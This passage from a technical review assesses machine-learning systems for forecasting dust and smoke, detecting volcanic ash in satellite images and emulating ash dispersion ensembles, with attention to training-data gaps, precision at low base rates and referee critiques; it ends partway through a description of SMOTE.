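The mismatch can also return when IFS-COMPO is upgraded. HYGEOS's *Upgrades in the CAMS global forecasting system* lists new versions in June 2023 and on 12 November 2024. The second changed the shape of the simulated dust particles and let them take up water. AIFS-COMPO's fine-tuning data include only about six months of the June 2023 version and none of the later one, which was in use for the last seven weeks of the test year. Harder and colleagues report scores for 2024 as a whole, so the effect of the change is unknown. ECMWF is preparing a larger change, a new CAMS reanalysis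 with more aerosol types and new emissions.

AI-GAMFS has a milder form of the problem. It was trained on MERRA-2 but in daily use starts from GEOS-FP analyses, and Gui and colleagues ran it from both. Forecasts that started from MERRA-2 were better for the first 48 hours, with little difference after that. Switching to GEOS-FP probably did less harm because it uses the same model configuration as MERRA-2. The MERRA-2 runs also had an advantage because they were scored against MERRA-2.

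### Aurora and the Iraqi sandstorm

Microsoft's Aurora takes the idea of borrowed examples further than the other two systems. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) summarises its development. Its developers pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter network on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it for air pollution on CAMS analyses from October 2017 to May 2022 and on the CAMS reanalysis for 2003–2021. For the longer forecasts they used low-rank adaptation, the method the California team applied to Chronos-2.

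From June to November 2022, Aurora matched or beat CAMS on 76% of the pollution measures. Pretraining is meant to make up for the short pollution record by giving the network a good model of the winds before it trains on dust and smoke.

Microsoft cites a sandstorm in Iraq that Aurora predicted accurately one day ahead, but this is a single storm that the developers chose. A one-day forecast takes two of Aurora's 12-hour steps, and at that range some of the dust may already be in the starting state and the wind is easy to forecast. Aurora did less well when SynCast's developers tested it on the outbreak of late May 2022, even though its fine-tuning data may have included that storm. It also missed almost nine in ten high-pollution days in American cities.

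Its behaviour with unusual inputs is another reason for caution. Hu and colleagues added 5 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides to the starting state in every grid cell, far more than the background level in most places. Ozone fell in 89% of surface cells, as chemistry would generally lead one to expect, but in some it fell below zero. Impossible values are at least easy to spot. Hu and colleagues warn that the model probably also produces combinations that are possible but chemically wrong, and nobody would notice those. (AIFS-COMPO has a built-in constraint that keeps concentrations from going negative.)

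### Forecasting without a source term

A physics-based model adds estimated emissions of dust and smoke to the air at every step, but AIFS-COMPO has no emissions input. Its only inputs are the two starting states and such things as terrain, location and the position of the sun. Harder and colleagues name emissions as an input for future versions, and Gui and colleagues plan to add emission inventories to AI-GAMFS. Aurora's inputs include monthly average emissions of four gases from human activity, but nothing on fires or deserts. For now, these networks must infer new dust and smoke from the weather and from what is already in the air. Harder and colleagues did not test how AIFS-COMPO handles each hazard, so this can only be inferred from its inputs.

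Wind-raised dust should be the easiest case. The inputs include surface wind, humidity and location, so the network can learn that a strong wind over the Taklamakan lifts dust. They don't include rainfall, soil moisture or vegetation, so the network can barely distinguish a desert that got wet last week from a dry one. Sea salt also depends on wind, but not on soil moisture or vegetation, which may be why AIFS-COMPO did better on sea salt than on dust.

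If a fire is already burning, its smoke is in the forecast's starting state. The network can predict how that smoke will move downwind, and it may have learned that thick smoke over a forest usually means more smoke tomorrow. But it has no measurement of the fire's heat, so it has little basis for distinguishing a growing fire from a dying one.

Hu and colleagues tested this in Aurora on three large fires of 2022, in Spain, Alaska and central Russia, using carbon monoxide as a marker for smoke. In the CAMS forecast for Spain, the plume stayed dense near the fire and drifted north for two days. In Aurora's forecast, it had thinned and blurred after 24 hours. Results for the other two fires were similar. CAMS is also a forecast, so the difference doesn't prove that Aurora was wrong. Still, one would expect a model with no source term to produce a plume that fades while its fire burns.

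AIFS-COMPO did better in one case, the North American fire season of 2024. Its five-day forecast still reproduced a strong peak in optical depth, while the physics-based forecast had clearly worsened. That peak is for a whole continent, where much of the smoke may have been days old, so it depends more on transport than on new emissions, unlike the mostly fresh smoke that people breathe near a fire.

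AIFS-COMPO has no information about fires that start after the forecast begins. At best, it can add a little smoke wherever the weather is hot, dry and windy, because training to minimize squared error favors an average of the possible outcomes. Physics-based forecasts that reuse the latest satellite measurements of known fires also miss new ones, so the learned model is at no disadvantage in this respect.

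Results from Foehn give a rough idea of how much emission inputs improve forecasts. The model traces the air arriving at each place back along its path and adds up the fire and human emissions it passed over. Kheder and colleagues found that these inputs lowered the error of Foehn's probability forecasts by 6 to 8% at two to seven days ahead. That average covers all inhabited land, most of which is free of smoke on most days, so the benefit near fires could be much larger. Foehn uses the fires burning on the day the forecast starts, so it can't account for fires that start later.

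*Welcome from CAMS and ECMWF* (Flemming, 2026) divides the error of CAMS forecasts into a part that grows with lead time, mainly because the weather forecast gets worse, and a baseline present from the start. AIFS-COMPO reduces the growing part. For most variables the baseline is much larger, and Flemming attributes it mainly to errors in the model and in emissions. In a 2024 wildfire episode in North America, satellite data greatly improved the PM2.5 forecast for the first day, but by the fifth day the forecast was poor. Flemming proposes, among other things, predicting fire emissions with machine learning, as FIRA tries to do.

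Volcanic eruptions are the hardest case for these models. Neither AIFS-COMPO nor AI-GAMFS has a variable for volcanic ash. AIFS-COMPO does have sulphur dioxide, so it could probably forecast the gas cloud's movement downwind once satellites had measured the gas and CAMS had added it to the analysis. Ash would raise the optical depth that satellites measure, and an analysis with no ash category would assign the excess to another aerosol, perhaps dust. The network would then forecast a dust cloud at a height the satellites had not measured, and it would add no new material even if the volcano kept erupting for days. A physics-based ash model can take the eruption's height and mass as inputs as soon as someone estimates them.

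## Volcanic ash in satellite images: training on simulated scenes and on Mount Etna

A physics-based ash model requires the location, height and amount of ash. Monitoring centres get most of this information from satellites. They will soon need more of it, because the International Civil Aviation Organization expects those that warn airlines about ash to publish quantitative ash information by late 2027, according to *Leveraging machine learning techniques and SEVIRI data to detect volcanic clouds* (Naranjo, Guerrieri and colleagues, 2026).

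Forecasting where ash will go requires first identifying which pixels of a satellite image contain it now. Examples are scarce for this task too. SEVIRI, the imager on Europe's Meteosat Second Generation weather satellites, scans Europe and Africa every 15 minutes, but few of its images contain ash, and nobody knows exactly how much ash is in those.

### What infrared shows

Satellite operators convert the infrared radiation measured at each wavelength into a brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off that much radiation. A thin ash cloud over warm sea blocks more of the sea's radiation at a wavelength of about 11 micrometres than at 12, so the scene looks colder at 11. Water droplets and ice have the opposite effect, so a pixel that looks colder at 11 micrometres than at 12 probably contains ash. This test dates from 1989 and works day and night.

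The ash test fails in several common situations. Eruptions carry water vapour upwards, and ice can form on the ash particles and hide their signal. When the ash cloud is opaque, the satellite receives radiation only from its top, and the difference between the channels disappears. Quartz-rich desert soil can give a negative difference with no ash present. Sulphur dioxide often travels with ash but absorbs at other wavelengths (7.3 and about 8.7 micrometres), so the test can miss gas-rich parts of the cloud.

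Forecasters often combine three channels into a false-colour image, in which ash looks red or brown and sulphur dioxide looks green. CIRA's *VIIRS Ash RGB* (2025), a guide from a research institute at Colorado State University, warns that such images work less well where there are ice clouds and do not show the ash's height or concentration.

Torrisi, Corradino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing detection of volcanic ash clouds from space with convolutional neural networks*, applied the 1989 test to three images of clouds from Mount Etna in Sicily. The test detected only 52 to 65% of the volcanic pixels, but 84 to 95% of the pixels it flagged were correct. Most of the pixels it missed contained mainly sulphur dioxide or ice.

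### Making training images from physics

After Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace in 2010, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built VADUGS, a neural network that estimates the height of the ash and its mass above each square metre of ground. It had almost no real examples to learn from, because SEVIRI had seen only a few large eruptions and nobody had measured the full distribution of ash in any of them. Bugliaro, Piontek and colleagues (2022), in *VADUGS*, describe how the team simulated the examples instead:

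1. The program picks one of twelve dates, the 15th of each month from February 2010 to January 2011, and one of about 103,000 points in SEVIRI's field of view. It reads the temperature, humidity, ozone and clouds there from ECMWF's analysis, and the infrared properties of the ground from a monthly map.
2. It adds a uniform layer of ash with a random concentration, a random top height of up to 18 km and a random thickness of up to 2.5 km. The ash has the optical properties of a sample collected about 6 km from Eyjafjallajökull in April 2010.
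3. A radiative transfer model, which calculates how the ground, gases, clouds and ash absorb and emit radiation, works out what SEVIRI would measure in seven infrared channels. It does this for 41 viewing angles, with and without the ash.
4. The program stores the simulated measurements together with the ash mass and height that produced them.

Physicists can calculate fairly reliably what image a known ash cloud will produce. Working back from an image to the ash is much harder, because different combinations of ash, cloud and surface can produce nearly the same image. The network learns to do this from about 40 million stored pairs, of which 965,268 (2.4%) contained ash.

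When preparing the training data, the team set the ash mass to zero in every scene where the simulated signal failed any of three tests, including the 1989 test. This trained the network to report no ash in many scenes that did contain it. The filter also removed nearly all examples with more than 6 or 7 grams per square metre at heights above 7 km. A referee of the paper by Bugliaro and colleagues pointed out that ash this dense mostly occurs near the volcano, where the plume is highest. The team considers the limitation minor in most situations because the real ash in their comparison had much lower masses, but that ash came from a cloud drifting over the South Atlantic.

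### How many flagged pixels contain ash

On a second set of simulated scenes, VADUGS detected 84% of the ash pixels with a false-alarm rate of 0.05. In the VADUGS paper, this rate is the share of ash-free pixels flagged by mistake, though the term is also used in the literature for the share of flagged pixels that are wrong. The share of VADUGS's flags that are correct also depends on how common ash is, so it can't be assumed to be 95%.

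Suppose ash covers 0.1% of an image of a million pixels. Of the 1,000 ash pixels, the network flags 840. Of the 999,000 ash-free pixels, it flags 5%, or 49,950. Only 840 of the 50,790 flagged pixels contain ash, which is 1.7%. In general, if ash covers a share π of the pixels, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

The team chose its flagging rule by comparing detections with false alarms. The last column below adds the precision for an image with 0.1% ash.

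| Rule for flagging a pixel | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 0.1% of pixels contain ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any estimated ash mass above zero | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.3% |
| Estimated mass above 0.1 grams per square metre | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1% |
| The same, and a channel difference of −0.6 °C or lower | 0.84 | 0.05 | 1.7% |

For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%. At 5%, VADUGS would wrongly flag around half a million pixels in every full SEVIRI image. The published maps of the Eyjafjallajökull cloud instead show a coherent plume and a few isolated pixels that may be mistakes, so the false-alarm rate must be much lower on real images than on simulated ones. The detection rate is also lower on real images.

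### VADUGS on real ash

Bugliaro and colleagues compared VADUGS with a satellite lidar, a laser instrument that measures particle height directly, on six passes over ash from the 2011 eruption of Puyehue-Cordón Caulle in Chile. The network's ash masses were on average 55% higher than the lidar's, which are uncertain by a factor of about two. The network's height estimates were much worse, with 86% of them below 8 km when the ash was 10 to 15 km up.

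VADUGS did worse on ash from Eyjafjallajökull, the volcano whose ash it was trained on, than on the Chilean ash. On 17 May 2010, two research aircraft sampled the Eyjafjallajökull cloud over the North Sea. Piontek, Bugliaro and colleagues (2021), in *The New Volcanic Ash Satellite Retrieval VACOS Using MSG/SEVIRI*, found that VADUGS strongly underestimated both the mass and the height of the ash throughout the flights. On 11 May, in the plume close to the volcano, it had estimated about 0.03 grams per square metre, while measurements from a light aircraft implied 0.5 to 4. Ash type was therefore not the main problem in these cases, and the height of the ash is a more likely cause. The Chilean ash was in very cold air above a warmer ocean, whereas the Icelandic ash was mostly below about 6 km, where it contrasts less with the surface. On 11 May there was also thin ice cloud above it.

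Piontek and colleagues compared VADUGS with a set of dispersion models, which calculate where the wind carries ash, for the week of 13–19 May 2010. When position errors of up to 100 km were allowed, VADUGS found about 30% of the grid cells where the models had ash, with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. If 0.1% of cells contained ash, those rates would give a precision of about 60%. VADUGS therefore raised fewer false alarms and missed much more ash than its scores on simulated scenes had suggested. The dispersion models are a rough standard, because they can put ash in the wrong place.

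Germany's weather service has used VADUGS since 2015, with surface temperatures from its own weather model instead of ECMWF's. This is a small covariate shift. In a test of its effect, raising the surface temperature by 2 °C changed the ash mass in the main plume by less than 3%, but some pixels close to the detection limit switched from clear to ash.

### A better simulation and the same gap

VACOS, the successor to VADUGS, was also trained entirely on simulated images, but these covered a wider range of weather and many types of ash. It uses four networks instead of one. On simulated scenes it detected 98.6% of the ash with a false-alarm rate of 0.008%. At those rates, its precision would be about 92% if 0.1% of pixels contained ash.

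The same part of VACOS found only about 60% of the Chilean ash pixels, even with a more lenient threshold. Flagging pixels by their estimated ash mass instead raised this to 65–75%. In the comparison with dispersion models, VACOS found almost 60% of the ash, twice as much as VADUGS, but its false-alarm rate was about 2%, 250 times the rate on simulated data. Some of those false alarms may be real ash whose position the models got wrong.

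Much of the gap probably arises because the team kept only simulated scenes in which the difference between the two channels was negative. The 1989 method sets its threshold at zero, so it necessarily detects 100% of the ash in these scenes, but it found 52 to 65% of the volcanic pixels in the three Etna images. The simulated scenes therefore leave out many of the cases that make real detection hard. They also contain no volcanic sulphur dioxide or desert dust, and their ash is always a single even layer.

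Most of the samples are tropical, because SEVIRI is above the point where the equator meets the Greenwich meridian and the team drew locations evenly across its view. VACOS's height errors were 5 to 10% near the equator and rose to 20% at 50 degrees north and south, and Iceland is further north than that. Piontek and colleagues suggest that the network mainly learned how temperature changes with height in the tropics.

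Even so, the better simulation improved results on real ash. On the Chilean cloud, VACOS's average height error was below 20%, compared with 70 to 75% for VADUGS, and its estimates broadly agreed with measurements from the two research aircraft over the North Sea. Ice clouds still caused errors. Near Eyjafjallajökull on 11 May, VACOS put the plume at 10 to 12 km when observers had reported 3 to 4.3 km, probably because it was measuring the thin ice cloud above.

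### Learning from Etna's eruptions

Etna produced 66 short, violent eruptions between December 2020 and February 2022. Naranjo and colleagues used 1,259 SEVIRI images from 49 of these events, and an expert outlined the volcanic cloud in each by hand. The network learned to recognise volcanic clouds containing any mixture of ash, ice and sulphur dioxide. Many of the clouds contained more ice than ash.

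Only 0.3% of the pixels were volcanic. The team kept all of them and added an equal number of non-volcanic pixels chosen at random, for a total of 2.2 million. On a random fifth of this set, the network had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 91.3%. This test was easy because neighbouring pixels of the same cloud were in both the training and test portions.

Balancing also changes the meaning of the network's probabilities, because it is a deliberate label shift. The team adjusted the probabilities until they were accurate on the balanced set, then flagged every pixel above 80%. In a set that is half volcanic, a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If only 0.3% of pixels are volcanic, the odds fall to

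4 × (0.003 / 0.997) ≈ 0.012

which is a probability of about 1.2%. Most flagged pixels had probabilities much closer to 100%, but the raw network was still bound to raise many false alarms on whole images.

The team dealt with this by tracking the plume. The program ignores everything more than 25 km from Etna until the network flags a pixel within that distance. It then follows the flagged cloud from image to image, searching only as far as the wind could have carried it, and a filter removes scattered pixels. Limiting the search raises the share of volcanic pixels in the area searched, which raises precision. If ash covered 10% of that area, even VADUGS's scores on simulated scenes would give a precision of 65%.

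Naranjo and colleagues tested the complete system on three eruptions they kept out of training. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-volcanic pixels left unflagged.

| Eruption | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 February 2021 | 92.3% | 66.0% | 82.9% |
| 4 March 2021 | 96.0% | 48.5% | 74.2% |
| 4 August 2024 | 78.1% | 84.2% | 92.0% |

The best balanced accuracy, 92%, is less impressive than it looks, because a system that never flagged anything would score 50%. In March 2021 the network scored 74% even though it missed more than half of the volcanic pixels. The test was also very small, covering only three eruptions of one volcano.

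Recall was high early in each eruption and fell as the cloud spread and thinned. The missed pixels contained little material, so estimates of total ash mass hardly changed. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that missing thin ash may still matter for aviation safety.

The high recall in August 2024 may be partly due to the reference outlines. Ordinary clouds surrounded the plume that day, and the expert outlined only the pixels that were clearly volcanic. This left fewer difficult pixels for the network to miss. Some of its false alarms may therefore have been real volcanic cloud.

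### A network that uses shape

Naranjo's network classifies each pixel separately. Torrisi and colleagues used a convolutional network, which also uses the surrounding pixels and can learn what a plume looks like. They had few labelled images, so they started with a network pretrained on millions of everyday photographs, then trained it on 372 false-colour images of Sicily, including rotated, flipped and skewed copies.

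They also tried two loss functions. The standard one gave a precision of 0.29, because background pixels vastly outnumber volcanic ones. The other, focal loss, reduces the weight of pixels that the network already classifies confidently, so that difficult pixels dominate training. It raised precision to 0.88 and left recall almost unchanged (0.91 against 0.90). Unlike the weighting of rare dust days, it gives more weight to difficult pixels whether they are volcanic or background.

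These scores are less reliable than Naranjo's. Of the 65 test images, 44 come from eruptions that also supplied training images, often taken only 15 minutes apart. This is the same kind of leak as in the California smoke benchmark. The paper's table of pixel counts also gives a precision above 0.99 and a recall of about 0.73, which do not match the reported scores. In one of the two eruptions not used in training, the network classified parts of thick weather clouds as volcanic cloud.

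### Other volcanoes, latitudes and kinds of ash

Both Etna papers test only on Etna, and both teams say they need images from other volcanoes. In 2026 both teams reported first steps towards wider use. Naranjo, Guerrieri and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network–Based Detection of the Etna Volcanic Cloud*, applied their network to images from SEVIRI's successor and report that it identified the cloud from Etna's eruption of 27 December 2025. Torrisi, Corradino and colleagues (2026), in *Global monitoring of volcanic clouds*, describe a system that uses American, European and Japanese satellites to cover the world. Neither abstract gives scores.

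Both networks will probably lose some accuracy at other volcanoes. The input with the most influence on Naranjo's network was the 7.3-micrometre channel, which responds to sulphur dioxide and to cold, thick clouds. The difference used in the 1989 test ranked tenth of 13. Relying on the 7.3-micrometre channel suits Etna's clouds, which are rich in gas and ice, but the network might do worse on a thin, dry cloud of nearly pure ash. In Torrisi's images, Etna is always close to the centre, and rotating or flipping them does not change that, so the network may have learned that plumes start in the middle of the picture.

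Ash also varies in composition and particle size, which Piontek's doctoral thesis found affect its optical properties to a similar degree. Simulated scenes can include any composition that a laboratory has measured, and VACOS covers many, whereas a detector trained on real images learns only the ash in those images.

Simulation can also provide exactly labeled ash over any surface, at any height and in any season, but every scene depends on the developers' assumptions about what ash clouds look like. Real images contain the ice, gas and ragged edges that those assumptions leave out. However, an expert labels real images by looking at them, so any ash the expert cannot see is marked as clear sky. None of the four detectors combines simulated and real images. A network trained on simulated scenes and fine-tuned on Etna's eruptions might gain from both, but its developers would need to test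 it on a volcano that supplied neither the ash samples nor the images.

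## Volcanic ash forecasts: enlarging a set of simulations with a neural network

Satellite images show where volcanic ash is now, but airlines also need to know where it will be in the next few hours. Nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres, each covering part of the world's airspace, forecast this with physics-based transport models. The models need an estimate of the eruption as input, and that estimate is poor in the first hours. Forecasters therefore run the models many times with different assumptions, and each run takes computing time. Mingari, Folch and colleagues (2025), in *Technical note*, trained a neural network on 256 such runs and used it to generate thousands more forecasts almost instantly.

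### From eruption to advisory

The Met Office, the UK's weather service, runs the London centre, which covers eruptions in Iceland. The Met Office's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash (QVA) Forecasts* outlines its method:

1. Forecasters estimate the source term and the properties of the ash. The Met Office calls these the eruption source parameters.
2. A transport model called NAME releases simulated particles, each representing a certain mass of ash. It moves them with the forecast winds, adds small random steps for turbulence, and removes ash by rain and settling.
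3. Forecasters combine the result with satellite and lidar observations.
4. They use an ensemble of 18 weather forecasts to see how much the result depends on the weather.

The London and Toulouse volcanic ash advisory centres began issuing quantitative forecasts on 27 November 2025, according to the Met Office's *Clearing the air* (2025). These give the expected ash concentration in twelve layers, each 5,000 feet deep, every three hours up to 24 hours ahead. They also give the probability that the concentration will exceed 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre. The older advisories showed only where ash was detectable. An airline can now compare the forecast with the concentration its engines are certified to withstand. ICAO (2026) expects the other seven centres to provide the service from 26 November 2026, a year earlier than the date Naranjo and colleagues give.

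### What forecasters don't know in the first hours

The two inputs that are hardest to pin down, the height of the ash and the mass erupted per second, are also among those that matter most, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Volcanic Ash*, a study of two recent eruptions. Forecasters often calculate the mass from the height, so an error in one carries over to the other. Salter, Webster and Saint (2024), in *Technical note*, give the rule used for the 2019 eruption of Raikoke, an island volcano in the north-west Pacific:

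*M* = 50.7 × 10⁷ × *H*⁴·¹⁵ × *U* × *D*

Here *M* is the fine ash emitted in grams per hour, *H* is the height of the plume above the summit in kilometres, *U* is an allowance for error in the rule, and *D* is the share of the erupted mass that is fine enough to travel far. Because of the exponent, overestimating *H* by 10% overestimates *M* by nearly 50%.

The Raikoke simulations used heights from 9 to 17 km, which changes the mass by a factor of 14. They varied *U* from one-third to 3, a factor of 9, and *D* from 0.5 to 20%, a factor of 40. The highest values of all three together give about 5,000 times as much ash as the lowest. The simulations also varied the eruption's duration from 9 to 15 hours, since nobody can know the duration until the eruption ends.

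In Raikoke's first hours, the weather was a smaller source of uncertainty than the eruption. Salter and colleagues found that 12 hours after the start, the choice among 18 weather forecasts used to drive NAME hardly affected the total mass of ash, though it did affect how the ash was split between north and south. By 36 hours, the choice made a large difference to the total as well. London's published probabilities are the share of its 18 weather scenarios in which ash exceeds a threshold. The Met Office says they account for uncertainty in the weather but not in the eruption.

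James (2024), in *How dependent are quantitative volcanic ash concentration and along-flight*, distinguishes uncertainty in a model's inputs, internal settings and structure. Running one model with many eruption and wind scenarios covers only uncertainty in the inputs.

Probabilities estimated from a small ensemble are also imprecise. If the true chance of dangerous ash at some point is 25%, an estimate from 18 independent runs is typically off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 256 runs. If the true chance is 2%, there is a 70% chance that none of the 18 runs will show dangerous ash there.

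### How the autoencoder makes new forecasts

Mingari and colleagues used an invented eruption of Garachico volcano on Tenerife, the scenario for Spain's first large-scale eruption drill on 26 September 2025. During the drill, the team supplied real-time ash forecasts from a transport model called FALL3D. They later trained the network on FALL3D simulations of the same scenario.

The reference eruption had a plume 9 km above the vent and emitted about 1,600 tonnes per second. The team varied the height by up to 30% either way (6.3 to 11.7 km), and the emission rate and the winds by up to 25%. They also varied a parameter that controls the height at which most of the ash leaves the plume. They covered these ranges efficiently with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once.

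Each run produced a map of the ash mass above each square metre, 24 hours after the eruption began. A map has 120 by 100 cells, each about 11 km across, or 12,000 numbers. The network is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each map into a short code and learns to rebuild the map from it. Training repeats these steps:

1. The first half of the network, the encoder, reads a map and outputs 16 means μ and 16 standard deviations σ.
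2. The program draws 16 random numbers, one from each of the normal distributions with those means and standard deviations. They are the map's code.
3. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into a map of 12,000 numbers.
4. The program calculates the loss and adjusts the roughly 700,000 adjustable numbers in both halves to reduce it.

The loss has two parts:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ (*x* − *x*′)² + β × ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

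The first part is the average squared difference between the original map *x* and the rebuilt map *x*′ over the *N* = 12,000 cells. The second part is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, and it grows as they move away from those values. The second part, which the team gave a weight of β = 6, pushes the codes of all the training maps into a single cloud around zero. The random draw in step 2 also forces nearby codes to produce similar maps.

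After training, the encoder is no longer needed. To make a new forecast, the program draws 16 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and passes them to the decoder. The team generated up to 8,192 forecasts this way, almost instantly and without a supercomputer.

### Scores against 2,048 real simulations

To test the network, the team ran FALL3D 2,048 more times, using 2,048 GPUs on the European supercomputer LUMI. The table compares these runs with the 256 training runs and the generated forecasts. Scores for the generated forecasts are averaged over 20 ensembles. Ash amounts are in grams per square metre.

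| | 256 training runs | Generated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error of the ensemble mean | 0.108 | 0.20 |
| Average relative error of the mean, where it exceeds 5 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Root mean square error of the spread | 0.255 | 0.56 |
| Average bias of the spread | −0.004 | −0.17 |
| Mismatch between probability distributions, near the worst cells | 0.11 | 0.042 |

For both the mean and the spread (the standard deviation across the ensemble), the 256 training runs were about twice as accurate as the thousands of forecasts generated from them. The generated forecasts also varied too little. Mingari and colleagues reasonably consider a 3.4% error negligible compared with the usual gap between ash forecasts and observations.

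The generated ensemble did better only in the last row, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares histograms of ash mass in each grid cell and is zero if they are identical. With 256 runs sorted into 128 bins, each bin holds two runs on average, so the histogram is noisy even though every run is correct. The generated ensemble's score stops improving at 0.042 however many forecasts the team adds, so the remaining divergence is the network's error. If the mismatch from noisy histograms is inversely proportional to the number of runs, about 670 real simulations would match the generated ensemble's score.

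The team mapped the probability that ash exceeds hazard thresholds of 8, 16 and 20 grams per square metre. The generated maps look close to those from the 2,048 simulations, but the team gives no numerical score for them. These thresholds are also well above the two lowest aviation thresholds, which would correspond to 0.3 and 3 grams per square metre if all the ash lay in one 5,000-foot layer. On the same assumption, 8 grams per square metre would be a concentration of about 5 milligrams per cubic metre. The test therefore gives little evidence about the thin outer part of the cloud, where the lowest thresholds apply.

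Errors are also most likely there. The network couldn't reproduce detail smaller than about three grid cells, or 33 km, and it added a faint chequerboard pattern. Using a larger filter hardly helped.

### What the referees objected to

An anonymous referee found the results convincing and favoured publication in the first report on the preprint, *Comments to “Technical note”* (25 February 2026), published by *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*. The referee also asked what the method adds beyond saving computing time, whether it works beyond 24 hours, and why the team chose ranges of 30% and 25%.

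The second referee asked for major revision on 1 May 2026, in the public discussion of the *Technical note*. The referee's objections included that the team had tested only one hypothetical eruption at one forecast time, and that they had not compared the network with simpler ways of smoothing 256 runs, such as kernel density estimation, which replaces each run with a small bell curve. The missing comparison seems the strongest objection, since the network's only advantage is on a score that penalises ragged histograms.

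The referee also questioned the saving in computation. If a new eruption needs a new network, a centre must first run 256 simulations and then train on them. That is an eighth of the 2,048 simulations in the test set, but about 14 times London's 18 weather scenarios. Mingari and colleagues say that operational ensembles usually have only a few tens of members.

The referee also objected to some of the wording. The 2,048 simulations are a model's output, so matching them doesn't show that a forecast matches the "true distribution" of ash. The generated maps may not obey physical laws such as conservation of mass, because the decoder doesn't solve the equations. Mingari posted replies on 27 August and 15 September 2026.

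### Eruptions outside the simulated range

The autoencoder reproduces the range of eruptions in its training simulations and can't generate one outside it, even if it produces 8,192 forecasts instead of 256. The plumes in those simulations reach 11.7 km at most. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *QVA Service Update* includes a London exercise in which Hekla, in Iceland, produces a 15 km plume. By the rule used for Raikoke, an eruption with a 15 km plume emits nearly three times as much ash as one with an 11.7 km plume, and the higher plume also reaches different winds.

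The range for the emission rate is narrower still, at 25% either way, while the Raikoke study allowed a factor of three either way for error in the height rule alone. The narrow range matters less for the emission rate because the ash mass in the air is proportional to it. If an eruption emits twice the estimated mass, forecasters can double the values on every map. An error in plume height or wind can't be corrected this simply because it changes where the ash goes.

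Larger ensembles can even hide errors in the assumed heights. A probability of 25% from 8,192 forecasts has a sampling error of only half a percentage point, but that figure does not include any error in the heights.

The rarest forecasts within the range are also uncertain. About 350 of the 8,192 generated maps will have codes with at least one number more than 3 away from zero. If the training codes follow the same distribution, only about 11 of the 256 training maps have such codes, so the decoder was trained on very few of the codes that produce the most unusual maps. Mingari and colleagues did not score those maps separately.

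### Emulators that accept a new source estimate

Salter and colleagues emulated NAME with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that interpolates between known runs. They used 1,000 existing simulations of Raikoke, 750 for training and 250 for testing. Unlike the autoencoder, their emulator takes the plume height and other source parameters as inputs, so forecasters can estimate the ash from a 13 km plume. It also gives an error range that generally widens further from the training runs, so forecasters can see when it is extrapolating. Between 93 and 97% of the test runs fell within the 95% ranges, close to the expected 95%.

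Each emulator predicts only one number, such as the total ash over a region at a given hour, so detail is lost. Salter and colleagues trained some emulators on all the weather scenarios together and others on one scenario each, with only 22 to 45 runs. The single-scenario emulators were more precise because, once the weather is fixed, the amount of ash depends quite predictably on the source.

They used the emulators to rule out source estimates that conflict with satellite data. For each set of source parameters, they calculated

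*I* = |*z* − *E*| / √(*V*ₑₘ + *V*ₒ + *V*ₘ)

where *z* is the satellite's ash total and *E* the emulator's prediction. The three variances represent the emulator's error, the observation's error and the faults of NAME itself. They rejected the parameters if *I* was 3 or more. One simulation had nearly four times as much ash at 36 hours as the satellite showed, which would normally count against its source parameters. The emulators showed that the same parameters could match the satellite under two or three of the other weather scenarios.

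Satellites miss some of the ash, and Salter and colleagues note that the satellite totals may be too low by up to a factor of ten. Fitting an emulator to such data could rule out an accurate estimate of the eruption.

Neural networks can also emulate atmospheric transport. *Uncertainty assessment in satellite-based greenhouse gas emissions estimates using emulated atmospheric transport* (2025) uses one called GATES to reproduce footprints, which are maps of the upwind areas that influence a gas measurement. Training took about 10 hours on one GPU. The team trained four copies from different random starting weights, and their disagreement gives some indication of uncertainty. GATES has not been tested on ash, which, unlike these gases, settles out of the air.

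*VONA-DL* (Corradino, Torrisi and Basile, 2026) presents a model that learns from SEVIRI satellite images to forecast an ash cloud's movement a short time ahead. Such a model extends a cloud that is already visible, so it doesn't need an estimate of the source, but it does need images of real eruptions.

| Method | What it trains on | What it produces | What a new eruption requires |
|---|---|---|---|
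| Autoencoder | 256 simulations of one eruption | Maps of total ash at one time | Probably new simulations and training |
| Gaussian processes | 22 to 750 simulations of one eruption | One total per region and time, with an error range | New simulations and fitting |
| GATES | Simulated footprints for many gas measurements | A footprint for each measurement | Adaptation to ash first |
| VONA-DL | Satellite images | Short-range forecasts of the visible cloud | Clear images of it |

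The Met Office's list of methods for the London centre includes no learned emulator. The centres in the United States, Australia and New Zealand use HYSPLIT, another physics-based transport model, according to the NOAA Air Resources Laboratory's *Making flights safer from volcanic ash*. An emulator would probably be most useful during an eruption, when each new observation of the plume's height makes the previous set of simulations out of date.

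## Creating artificial extreme events for training

Developers can simulate a volcanic eruption of any size, as the developers of the ash detectors did, because the eruption is an input to the model. A dust storm or heatwave develops from the weather, so researchers first have to find weather that produces one. They have tried three methods: interpolating between rare cases already on record, copying simulations that are heading towards an extreme, and searching for a small change to past weather that would have caused one. Only the last two can produce events more extreme than those on record. There is little evidence so far that training on artificial extremes improves forecasts of real ones.

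### Filling the gaps between smoke readings

The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique makes new rare cases out of old ones. *SMOTE* (2011) sets out the procedure:

1. Take a rare case *x* and find its *k* nearest neighbours, the rare cases with the most similar values.
2. Pick one of these neighbours, *y*, at random.
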